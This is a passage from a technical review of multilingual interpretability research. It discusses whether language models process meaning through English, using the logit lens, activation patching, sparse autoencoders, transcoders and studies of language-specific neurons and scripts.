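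| Positive, English | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| Negative, text's own language | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| Negative, English | 0.139 | 0.161 |

Wu and colleagues describe steering with English words as about as effective as steering with words in the text's own language. In three of the four comparisons, the text's own language had a larger effect in the intended direction, the opposite of what Schut and colleagues found. In the fourth, Chinese words meant to make the text more positive made it more negative. All the changes are about as small as the variation between runs, so the experiment can't show which language works better.

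### Models with less English, or none

If the shared space is English only because the training text was mostly English, training on a different mix of languages should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng et al., 2024) compares three models of 13 billion parameters. Llama-2's training text was 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of Japanese and English. When the models wrote Japanese, the lens showed English in Llama-2's middle layers, both languages in Swallow's and mostly Japanese in LLM-jp's.

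LLM-jp behaved differently when it wrote languages that were almost absent from its training. As a pivot, its middle layers favoured whichever of Japanese and English was closer to the target language, so they favoured Japanese when writing Chinese, and English when writing French.

A model's dominant language may influence its answers as well as their wording. Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The correct answer is April, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and April appeared only in later layers. LLM-jp didn't show this shift from September to April. This is only one example, and September may be the most common answer in Llama-2's training text, which could explain the result whether or not the model stores the answer in English.

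The pattern also holds for Chinese. Wu and colleagues found that when Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 model, which supports 23 languages. When the model translated English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, but English still had the highest probability.

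The Japanese signal is hard to interpret because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. Trinley and colleagues used a word list designed to limit this overlap. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applied the lens to models reasoning in Japanese, classifies tokens only as English or non-English because it could not separate Japanese from Chinese.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues avoided the problem by examining features instead of tokens. They trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. They also trained a model on only those four.

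They then trained cross-layer transcoders, which are networks that reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks using a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so researchers can trace how features influence each other and the final word. To measure how multilingual a feature f is, the team computed

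H(f) = −(1 / log 5) Σ p_l log p_l,

where p_l is the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language l. The score is 0 for a feature that is active in one language, 0.43 for one divided equally between two, and 1 for one divided equally among all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so English can't be the source of its shared features. The traces also suggested that English was not always necessary in the other models. In some traces, the model trained on 90% English reached its answer without the late group of English features that appeared elsewhere.

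English still had some influence. As its share of the training text grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages' features overlapped more with each other, at 89%, which is evidence against English being the hub that connects them.

This is the best evidence that a shared space can form without a dominant language, but it comes from models with at most 178 million parameters. The team found a similar rise and fall in Llama-3.2-1B but not in their 4-layer models. Like ILO, the score records only which languages are present, so a feature can score highly without representing any meaning that translations share.

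### What the lens can't say

The logit lens can return only tokens from the vocabulary, so it returns words from some language even if a state represents a concept in no particular language. English words may be only the closest available matches for that concept.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, the first for the concept of a flower and the second for language. The unembedding row for "flower" is (0.9, 1) and the row for 花 is (0.6, −1). The English row has the larger first coordinate, which Wendler and colleagues suggested would be the case in a model trained mostly on English. The lens scores each word by multiplying the state's coordinates by the matching coordinates in the word's row and adding the results.

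| State | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (10, 0) | 9 | 6 | 95% |
| English (10, 3) | 12 | 3 | 99.99% |
| Chinese (10, −3) | 6 | 9 | 5% |

The neutral state contains no information about language, but the lens assigns the English word "flower" a probability of 95%. A researcher who saw only the top token couldn't distinguish the neutral state from the English one. Later layers can produce Chinese from the neutral state by changing the second coordinate, without translating anything.

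The image results fit this explanation well. When LLaVA is shown a red square, the word "red" is more plausibly the closest label for a state that represents the colour than a sign that the model has translated the image into English. Similarly, in the comma results, "and" may just be the nearest word for the continuation of a list.

Decoded words can also be a poor guide to how concepts are arranged. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for the same concepts in three models and listed the 20 words that each vector promoted most. On average, two models' lists for the same concept shared about one word, although the similarities between concepts were more consistent across models. Much of the wording therefore depends on each model's vocabulary and unembedding.

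Another difficulty is that the unembedding was trained only on the last layer's output. Earlier layers may represent the same information in different directions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable for this reason, and reported that it failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM. Wu and colleagues found no clear intermediate language in BLOOM, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. This result may be due more to the lens failing than to BLOOM's balanced training.

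The tuned lens is meant to correct for the change of directions. For each layer, researchers train a transformation that converts the intermediate state into a prediction of the final one, then apply the unembedding. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided this method because it would erase the evidence they were looking for. If the model is about to write Chinese, the training rewards converting an English-like state into a Chinese one. The Jacobian lens, a newer method that uses a state's average effect on the final layer, also assigns one direction to each vocabulary token, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains.

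*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) measured how much the choice of method affects the results. It applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric method to the same states in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The geometric method, which follows Shani and Basirat's, estimates which language's states a new state resembles most.

The three methods gave different results. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens assigned the most probability to English, while the tuned lens assigned the most to the language of the question. In Llama-3.1, the logit lens still indicated English at layers where the geometric method already indicated the question's language. The difference persisted throughout training in the two models for which the researchers had saved copies.

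The geometric results are mixed evidence for a language-neutral space. In Aya-23, states shifted markedly but temporarily towards English. In Apertus, a highly multilingual model, states often resembled those of another language more than those of the question's language, but that other language was almost never English. The method is also biased because it learns to recognise the language of the input, and a state could keep a clear trace of French while representing its content in an English-like way.

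Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of multilingual processing and that no ground truth exists for deciding which is right. Their results still show that the training mix matters. When they used the logit lens on translations between languages other than English, English competed most strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23, and least in Apertus. The lens detects a real property of these models, but that property could be English content or only a closer match to English labels.

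### A pivot or an accent

English words in the middle layers have two possible explanations. The model may use English as a pivot, in which case the content itself is in English and lacks any distinction that English doesn't make. Or the content may be independent of English, but represented by states that lie closer to English tokens than to those of other languages. Either could produce English-sounding output. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites evidence that some models prefer English word order even in languages with free word order, and overuse English-like vocabulary and syntax.

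Some experiments suggest that language is at least partly a separate component of a model's internal state. Schut and colleagues mixed a model's states for the same question about a capital city, asked in two languages. The output language changed, but the answers stayed about as accurate. Zhong and colleagues measured how the state of the Swallow model changed between layers 26 and 40, and averaged this change over 30 English–Japanese word pairs. Adding the average vector at layer 26 changed the top tokens from English to Japanese.

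Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to test this separation. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, then copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good translation of an unrelated sentence.

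In Gemma-3-4B, copying the layer 16 state from a successful translation into English made the model write English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and the output became much more similar to the correct English translation of the original sentence. The copied state must therefore have supplied only the language, while the model could still take the content from the rest of the prompt.

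Content became transferable one layer later. In a reading-comprehension test with four possible answers, copying the state from a language in which the model answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from unrelated questions stayed near chance. The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | English output | Content | Other closely related target languages |
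|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as an English default that the model later replaces with the target language. One vector works for every sentence, which fits a general bias toward English better than word-by-word translation. But this vector came from prompts with English as the target language, so the experiment doesn't show that a model writing Chinese passes through the same state. It also covers only the last token position, and the content that arrives a layer later could still reflect English distinctions.

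A more decisive test would be to remove the English component from the middle layers while the model translates from French into Chinese. If that component is only a superficial bias, the translation should still preserve the meaning of the French. If the model represents the content itself in English, the translation should get worse, and by more than when researchers remove an equally large component for another language.

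Ambiguous English words offer another test. English uses "seal" for both the animal and the stamp, while French has *phoque* and *sceau*, and German has *Robbe* and *Siegel*. A model that passed through the English word alone would sometimes translate *phoque* as *Siegel*. The absence of such errors would rule out only a pivot through the word alone, because an English-like state could include the context that distinguishes the two meanings.

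Distinctions that English lacks, such as French *tu* versus *vous*, could test whether the shared representation is English. If the representation preserves this distinction, the middle-layer state for *tu* should differ from the state for *vous* in a way that helps the model choose between German *du* and *Sie*. Researchers would have to copy the state for one pronoun into a run that uses the other and check whether the German pronoun changes. They would also have to block other routes, since attention lets the model retrieve the French pronoun from earlier positions without passing the distinction through the shared space.

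## Swapping a concept without changing the language

Researchers can test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language used to express it by copying one internal state over another. If the two are separate, researchers should be able to change the concept without changing the output language, or the reverse. A similarity score can't test this, because computing it doesn't change the model's processing.

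### How activation patching works

Activation patching takes two runs of the same model.

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save the state at one layer and one token position.
2. Run it on a target prompt and, at the same layer, overwrite the state at the matching position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with what each prompt produces on its own.

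For layer ℓ, target position i and source position i′, the replacement is

h_target(ℓ, i) ← h_source(ℓ, i′).

If the model still works correctly after a state from a German prompt is patched into a French prompt, the German state can replace the French one at that layer. Patching copies the whole vector, so it also tests differences that a similarity measure can ignore, such as the language coordinate in the earlier toy example.

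Qian and Scherrer used states from unrelated sentences as a control, because a change in output doesn't show what the copied state supplied. Researchers can also patch smaller parts of the network, as Lasnier and colleagues did with attention heads.

### A German book and a French lemon

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied patching to the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 32 layers. In one example, the source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, then gives the German for "book" and leaves the Italian blank. The target prompt uses the same format for French and Chinese, ending with the French for "lemon". Without patching, the model should answer *libro* to the first prompt and 柠檬 to the second.

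The researchers copied the state at the last token of the prompt, the opening quotation mark before the answer. They did this one layer at a time for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copied state | Answer to the French–Chinese prompt | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | *limone* | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | *libro* | book | Italian |

Neither prompt asks for *limone*. In the middle band, the copied state already specifies Italian as the output language but does not yet contain the concept of a book, so the model takes the concept of a lemon from the rest of the target prompt and writes it in Italian. Qian and Scherrer later found the same order, language before content, with whole sentences. The middle band was weaker in Llama-3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that the two steps overlap more in those models.

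Changing the concept without the language requires replacing the state at an earlier token, because the last token already holds the output language by the time it holds the concept. Dumas and colleagues therefore copied the state at the end of the German word for "book" over the state at the end of the French word for "lemon". They did this at a chosen layer and every later one, since the last token gathers the concept through attention over several layers. When the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave a very high probability to the Chinese word for "book". Starting later did not work, because the last token had already gathered the concept of a lemon.

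This swap works, but it could work without a shared concept. Replacing a word's state at every layer is close to replacing the word itself, and the model may simply be able to translate German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues set out two explanations. Either the model represents the concept independently of the input language and has one way of expressing it in Chinese, or it represents a concept specific to German and needs a separate mechanism for each pair of languages.

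### Averaging a concept over five languages

To decide between them, the team averaged the states for one concept over five prompts. The word to be translated was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, and the output languages varied too. When the team inserted this average into the French–Chinese prompt, the probability of the correct Chinese word was higher than with a single German state.

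Suppose that the state for a concept in language i is the sum of a shared concept c, a language part aᵢ and an error eᵢ. The average over k languages is then

c + (1/k) Σ aᵢ + (1/k) Σ eᵢ.

If the concept is shared, averaging keeps it at full strength while the other parts shrink. Averaging five errors that are independent and about the same size leaves about 45% of the original error. If there were five separate concepts instead, each would survive at a fifth of its strength, mixed with the other four. The parts of the model that handle German–Chinese translation should then do worse on the mixture than on an unmixed German state.

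Taking more samples doesn't explain the gain, because the probability did not rise when the researchers averaged over five different sets of German–Italian examples. Averaging over languages also raised the probability in five other models, including Aya-23.

They also inserted averaged states into prompts that ask for a definition. The model then wrote definitions about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. The averaged state therefore contains enough information for the model to both name and describe the concept.

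In the averaging experiment, however, one of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average included the state for the word the model had to write, and some of the increase could come from copying. The experiment also doesn't test whether the states are language-neutral, because all five could be close to English. The model's later layers can use a state that mixes languages, which is strong evidence that the states for these words are interchangeable across languages. But the model never computes such an average itself, so those layers may ordinarily receive states more specific to one language.

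### What the extra accuracy consists of

Körner and colleagues removed the possible leak by averaging over other languages. When the target prompt asked for a translation from French into English, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns with human translations and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. In one example, they inserted the concept of a mill into a prompt asking for the French translation of Estonian *seelik*, "skirt", and the model wrote *moulin*, "mill".

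They repeated this on 26 copies of EuroLLM saved during training. For most language pairs, at every stage of training, the model translated inserted concepts about as accurately as words in the prompt, or more accurately. The earliest copies often wrote gibberish, so equal accuracy there is weak evidence. A more informative comparison uses states from a task in which the model merely copied an English word. If EuroLLM had first built an English code and only later extended it to other languages, these English states should have worked well before the mixed ones did. The English states did slightly better early in training when the output was English. The mixed states did as well or better when the output was Chinese or Russian.

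This is better evidence of neutrality than Dumas and colleagues had, though an average over 42 prompts has an advantage over a single English prompt. But patching helped most when the model wrote in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, which suggests that the model turns the shared representation into some languages more reliably than others.

Native speakers then examined the errors, and some of the improvement turned out to have little to do with better translation:

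- French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model could answer "avocado", while the answer key expected "attorney". The inserted state moved the answer to "attorney".
- Spanish *mañana* means both "morning" and "tomorrow". Patching moved the answer from the former to the latter.
- French *tour* can mean "tower". The model had copied the word as English "tour", and patching produced "tower".

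Few other languages use one word for lawyers and avocados, so averaging across languages removes the ambiguity and leaves the sense that the words share. This may also account for part of the increase that Dumas and colleagues reported. However, an average that drops the second meaning of *avocat* would probably also drop the difference between *fleuve* and *rivière*. Averaging is therefore a good way to test what languages share, but not to find everything that a French state contains.

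Many of the remaining errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or a plural for a singular. Partly correct answers outnumbered completely wrong ones, so the inserted states often carried some information about the concept even when the model didn't produce the right word. For the rarest French and Spanish words, patching made the answers worse.

The pattern also depends on training data. OLMo-2, an English model whose training data included other languages mostly by accident, could also use the mixed states. But English states generally worked better in it, especially early in training. This difference was much smaller in EuroLLM and Apertus.

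Researchers can also use concept patching to compare training methods. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, placed a one-sentence summary in another language before each English training document. In Japanese, Hindi and Bengali, patching indicated a closer match between concepts than when the summaries were separate documents. Both versions contained the translated summaries, so the difference probably comes from pairing the same content in two languages.

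### One plural for many languages

Nouns such as "book" and "lemon" translate fairly directly. Grammar is a harder test because grammatical categories vary between languages. Turkish has no grammatical gender, and Finnish has many more cases than German. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B for features shared across languages that represent properties such as number, gender and tense.

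Using sentences in 23 languages, the researchers trained probes to detect each property in each language from the model's middle-layer states. They used a sparse autoencoder to split those states into features, then estimated which 32 features influenced each probe most. Across languages, these lists overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

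To test whether the probes relied on this overlap, the team removed features from Llama-3. Removing the quarter of the multilingual features that mattered in the most languages lowered average accuracy to 64%. Removing all the multilingual features lowered it only a little further, to 61%, which is near chance. The probes therefore relied mostly on a small set of widely shared features.

But the model may not use the same information as the researchers' probes when it writes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama-3 translated among English, French, German and Turkish. Setting one feature far above its usual value often turned a singular into a plural, or a present tense into a past one, without changing the other properties they checked. This is direct evidence that one feature can affect grammar in several languages.

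Changing a single feature did not work for some properties. The right strength varied with the property and the language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that a probe relied on heavily also seemed to have little effect on what the model wrote. The overlap in features between languages may be somewhat inflated, because the autoencoder was trained mostly on English text. It reconstructed other languages well, but it had less opportunity to learn features that occur only in them.

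*The Same but Different* reports related evidence from English and Chinese models, which appear to use the same circuit for grammatical processes that the two languages share.

### The opposite of "small"

A shared feature is more informative if researchers can follow what it does between the prompt and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to find which features led to the answer.

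The route was similar in all three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Alongside them, other features registered the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and selected "large", *grand* or 大. The researchers then replaced each part separately:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: "opposite" | "synonym", taken from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
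| Concept: "small" | "hot", taken from an English prompt | an opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | features for another language | an opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two replacements came from English and worked in French and Chinese prompts. This is hard to explain if the model finishes an answer in English and then translates it, since the replacements changed the reasoning before there was an answer to translate. For the language swap, Lindsey and colleagues changed early features that detect the language of the prompt, while *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* changed the output language through a few features in the last layers. The language therefore seems adjustable at both ends of the network.

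The synonym features needed six times their normal strength, although they began to take effect at about four times normal in every language. Amplifying features this much can have effects that the model's ordinary states would not. The circuits also differed across the three prompts. Of 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in every prompt's simplified diagram. The step from "opposite" to "large" works partly by changing where the model directs its attention, which the method could not trace.

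The shared features for largeness often acted more strongly on the English words for "large" than on those in other languages. The words in other languages depended more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's representation is multilingual, with English as its default output. The concept can be interchangeable across languages even though the model produces English words more directly.

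To see whether the example was typical, they gave the model paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, then compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was low near the input and output and higher in the middle. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a writing system. This fits the earlier evidence that larger models share more across languages, but a comparison of only two models can't separate the effect of size from other differences.

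### Similar features that don't swap well

The active features in two languages can overlap without the features' values being interchangeable. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this with school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They used five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages.

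For each layer they trained two sparse autoencoders. One learned only to reconstruct the model's states. The other, which they call GI-SAE, also learned to give similar features to states from the same problem. For state i, the extra term in its loss is

−log [ Σ exp(s(i, j)) over j from the same problem / Σ exp(s(i, j)) over all other j ],

where s is the cosine between two sets of feature values, multiplied by 10. The term falls as states from one problem become more alike than states from different problems.

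Bogdanov and Huang then took two solutions to the same problem in different languages and found the features active in both. They replaced those features' values in one solution with the values from the other and left the rest of the state alone. To measure the disturbance, they compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after, p and q, using

KL = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero if nothing changes. They subtracted the result for pairs in the same language and divided by the number of features swapped.

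| Model | Shared features, ordinary autoencoder | Shared features, GI-SAE | Average change in CKA | Layers with less disturbance per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | +0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | +0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | +0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | +0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | +0.33 | 0 of 16 |

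GI-SAE increased similarity at nearly every layer but improved interchangeability at only 39 of 78 layers. Llama had the largest gain in CKA, but its interchangeability improved at fewer than half of its layers. Gemma shared almost all its active features from the start, yet swapping their values using the ordinary autoencoder changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Some of this change is expected because a swap in Gemma replaces more than 110 of the 128 active features.

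The effect of the swaps depended on the problem. Values from a different problem, or the right values assigned to the wrong features, were more disruptive in 25 of 28 comparisons. But the most consistently shared features marked things like the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces an answer, so some of the sharing concerns a solution's layout rather than its mathematics.

Dividing by the number of features also makes GI-SAE look better, because it usually has more features to swap. At layer 17 of the smaller Qwen model, the disturbance per feature fell from 0.046 to 0.029, which counts as an improvement. But the number of shared features rose from about 19 to 47, so the total disturbance rose by more than half.

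GI-SAE changes how researchers describe the model's states but leaves the model itself unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that making a model's languages more similar is unhelpful. Arivazhagan and colleagues' training penalty did change the model, and it improved zero-shot translation. Bogdanov and Huang's results show that an autoencoder trained to find common features can find more of them without finding ones that the model treats alike.

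### Sentences, longer texts and rarer languages

Most patching experiments use single words because a word's concept is concentrated at one or a few positions. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from 200 words, all for things that can be pictured. They did not test culturally specific words such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. Körner and colleagues included some abstract words but used only nouns, and Schut and colleagues' results suggest that prepositions and articles behave differently.

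Copying a single state has much less effect on whole sentences. In one set of tests, Qian and Scherrer copied states between two translations into English, for example a good one from Hindi and a poor one from Kashmiri. At layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, a state from the same sentence raised the poor translation's score by 1.8 points on chrF++, a 100-point measure of overlap in characters and words. A state from the wrong sentence lowered it by 2.4 points. The difference shows that the state carries some of the content, but most of a sentence is spread over its other positions. This test doesn't show whether the model represents who did what to whom in a common form.

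Short prompts may also understate feature sharing between languages. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap between features active in English and French versions of a text grows with its length. A longer text gives unrelated features more chances to become active in both versions, so they compared the first and last sentences of translated paragraphs separately. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, while unrelated paragraphs showed the reverse pattern. This contrast suggests that the model represents the meaning more fully as context accumulates. The results are preliminary and cover only one pair of closely connected languages.

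Patching has a more basic problem in languages with little training data, because the model may be unable to write the words at all. EuroLLM largely failed to translate Welsh and Swahili words even without intervention, so when a swap into either language fails, we can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or just can't write the word. Training also matters for widely spoken languages. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how often the same concepts became active in English and Mandarin versions of a sentence. GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, showed almost no sharing beyond chance, while the multilingual Llama and Qwen models showed more.

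## Neurons and features that serve a single language

Even a model whose languages share all their concepts needs some parts that work for only one language, such as those that process French words or produce Korean ones. Researchers disagree about how much else these parts do. The common code could still be complete if they only convert text into it and back, but not if they also handle meaning.

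### An entropy measure for neurons

To find such parts, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through several models and counted how often each feed-forward neuron had a value above zero. Suppose a neuron is active on 72% of French tokens, 4% of Chinese ones and 4% of Vietnamese ones. Dividing each rate by their sum gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy of these normalised rates p_k is

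H = −Σ p_k log p_k = −(0.90 log 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 log 0.05) = 0.39.

A neuron that is active equally often in all three languages has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, and one that divides its activity equally between two has an entropy of 0.69. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Entropy depends only on the proportions, so a neuron active on 0.9% of French tokens and 0.05% of the tokens in each of the other two languages would also score 0.39. They therefore excluded neurons that were rarely active in every language. In the largest Llama-2 model, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language.

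A neuron labeled "language-specific" may serve more than one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough. The label also depends on which languages researchers test, since a neuron for Romance languages looks specific to French if French is the only Romance language included.

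In the largest Llama-2 model, the 1% of neurons selected as language-specific came to about 23,000. Each language other than English had between 5,000 and 6,200, some of them shared, while English had 836. About 7,000 were in the second layer, where they made up roughly a quarter of all neurons. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. The team's 1% cut-off determined the total, so it doesn't show how many such neurons the model has, but the concentration in early and late layers is a real finding.

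### Switching them off

When Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero, the models became much worse at predicting text in that language and usually only slightly worse in others. The effect was less selective when the largest Llama-2 model answered open-ended questions. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of the answers on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
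|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Removing a language's own neurons reduced performance in that language the most, but removing the Spanish neurons reduced performance in French almost as much as removing the French ones did. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

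In one example, the prompt was a request in simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest. Without its Chinese neurons, the model still described a climber's excitement at the summit, but it answered in a mixture of traditional characters and English and wrote the mountain's name partly in Latin letters.

### Forcing the output language

Activating a language's neurons can correct a model that answers in the wrong language. Llama-2 answered 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of its Indonesian neurons to their average for Indonesian text, the share rose to 99%, and the answers were rated slightly higher.

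Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, instead selected neurons by how well their average value over a text separated one language from the rest, using 3,000 texts in six languages. For each language, they kept the 1,000 neurons whose averages were most reliably high in texts in that language and the 1,000 whose averages were most reliably low. Most of these neurons were again in the first and last few layers, and in a small XGLM model no two languages shared more than 5% of them.

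The team then fixed these neurons at their median values for a language and had the models generate text without a prompt. The share of texts in the intended language, averaged over the six languages, rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM, but only from 15% to 36% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The texts weren't always sensible, and one Spanish example was a repetitive list of South American countries.

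Kojima and colleagues also tested translation, which shows more about whether meaning is preserved. They asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it. Forcing the German neurons in Llama-2 raised the share of German output from 0% to 66% and BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7. Much of the content therefore survived. XGLM and BLOOM also produced more German, but it was seldom a translation.

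The neurons had much less influence when the prompt named a language. When it specified German, forcing the neurons of another language changed the output to that language at most 3% of the time. But when the prompt specified Japanese, forcing the Chinese neurons made 96% of the output Chinese. The choice of language seems to depend on many parts of the network, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise found no single neuron that controls it.

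### Language features in the residual stream

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features instead of neurons. They took each feature's average activation in one language and subtracted its average across nine others. In most languages, one feature stood out at a given layer.

To remove a feature with direction d, scaled to length 1, from a state x, they computed

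x′ = x − (d · x) d.

Removing a language's top two features harmed the prediction of text in that language much more than in others. In some layers, removing both French features harmed the prediction of French by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, perhaps because each can partly replace the other. The separation between languages was again incomplete, since at six layers of the smallest Gemma 2 model the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

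These features seem to track the language of the surrounding text as well as the word itself. When a French or Korean noun followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature was more active on it than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. The effect was stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The test used only a few simple sentences.

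### Hindi in Latin letters

A Hindi neuron might respond to Hindi as a language or only to its usual script, Devanagari. To separate the two, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used the entropy measure to select neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They then used a program to transliterate the texts into Latin letters, which kept the words and their order, and selected units again. A unit that responds to Hindi itself should appear in both selections.

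The two sets had few units in common. Their overlap (shared units as a fraction of all those selected) was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. When the team kept the script but shuffled the words within each sentence, the overlap was about 0.60. If the two sets are the same size, these values mean that they share about 20%, 40% and 75% of their units.

The units selected for the converted text had almost no overlap with the English units either. Even removing the accents from the Latin version changed many of the selected units. In the smaller Llama, the overlap between neurons for the two scripts rose towards the middle layers but peaked at about 0.3, so the difference isn't confined to the input. The overlap between features stayed low throughout.

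"Hindi neuron" may therefore be a misleading name for many of these units. The entropy measure can't distinguish a language from its script if all the text in that language uses one script. Shared characters may also explain the overlap between Chinese and Japanese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a different selection method, classified almost all Chinese neurons as shared with Japanese.

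But script can't explain everything. French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use Latin letters, and Tang and colleagues found thousands of neurons for each. Those neurons could respond to familiar words and word fragments, which would also explain why shuffling matters so little. Deng and colleagues' features also respond to context. So the neurons and features called "language-specific" respond to some mixture of script, vocabulary and surrounding text, and surprisingly little to word order.

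### How far the script result goes

Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts in separate subspaces even when they understand both. They tested understanding by having the models translate into English, and scored the similarity to a human translation. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B:

| | Usual script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
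| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The model handled Russian and Bulgarian well in Latin letters, but Korean and Urdu very poorly. The overlap for Korean and Urdu may be low simply because the model couldn't process the text. Llama-3-8B, which handled Latin-letter text better than Llama-3.2-1B, also had higher overlap.

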